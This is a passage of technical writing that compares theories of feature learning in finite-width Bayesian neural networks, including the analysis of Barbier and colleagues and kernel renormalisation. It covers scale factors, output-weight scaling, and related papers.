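| | Barbier and colleagues | Kernel renormalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Order $d^2$ | Order $p$ |
| Inputs | Gaussian | Any fixed data set |
| Labels | From a network of the same form | Any |
| Gaussian assumption | Outputs of several networks on one new input | Weighted sums of one unit's outputs over the examples |
| What training adds | Quadratic part, then individual rows of $W$ | One scale factor per layer |

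The two accounts agree where they overlap. For Gaussian inputs and $n$ proportional to $d$, the infinitely wide network already reduces to ridge regression on the inputs, so rescaling its kernel can only change the penalty. They disagree mostly about whether this counts as feature learning. Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) say that it does in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*. They calculate that training shifts the second moments of the first-layer weights by a finite amount, roughly proportional to $n/p$, and makes the weights correlated, although the predictor is still a Gaussian process with a rescaled kernel. The distance between two image classes in feature space also peaks at an intermediate $T$, and the peak nearly disappears when the labels are random. Barbier and colleagues call learning "weak" feature learning when the student's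 rows don't overlap with the target's, and reserve the strong form for specialisation.

According to *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024), a network with $D$ outputs has a $D\times D$ matrix in place of the scalar $q$. In convolutional networks, each pair of image positions has its own factor, so training can change the kernel's shape as well as its size.

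The results also differ in the scale of the output weights. The Bayesian results above use output weights of standard size, while Demir and Doğan, like Ba and colleagues, make the initial output small, which forces the first-layer weights to change. Several theories of the small-output case track a full $n\times n$ kernel matrix for every layer. Baglioni and colleagues instead treat this case with their few scale factors. They attribute the lower test error mainly to a smaller spread of the predictions, whose average changes little.
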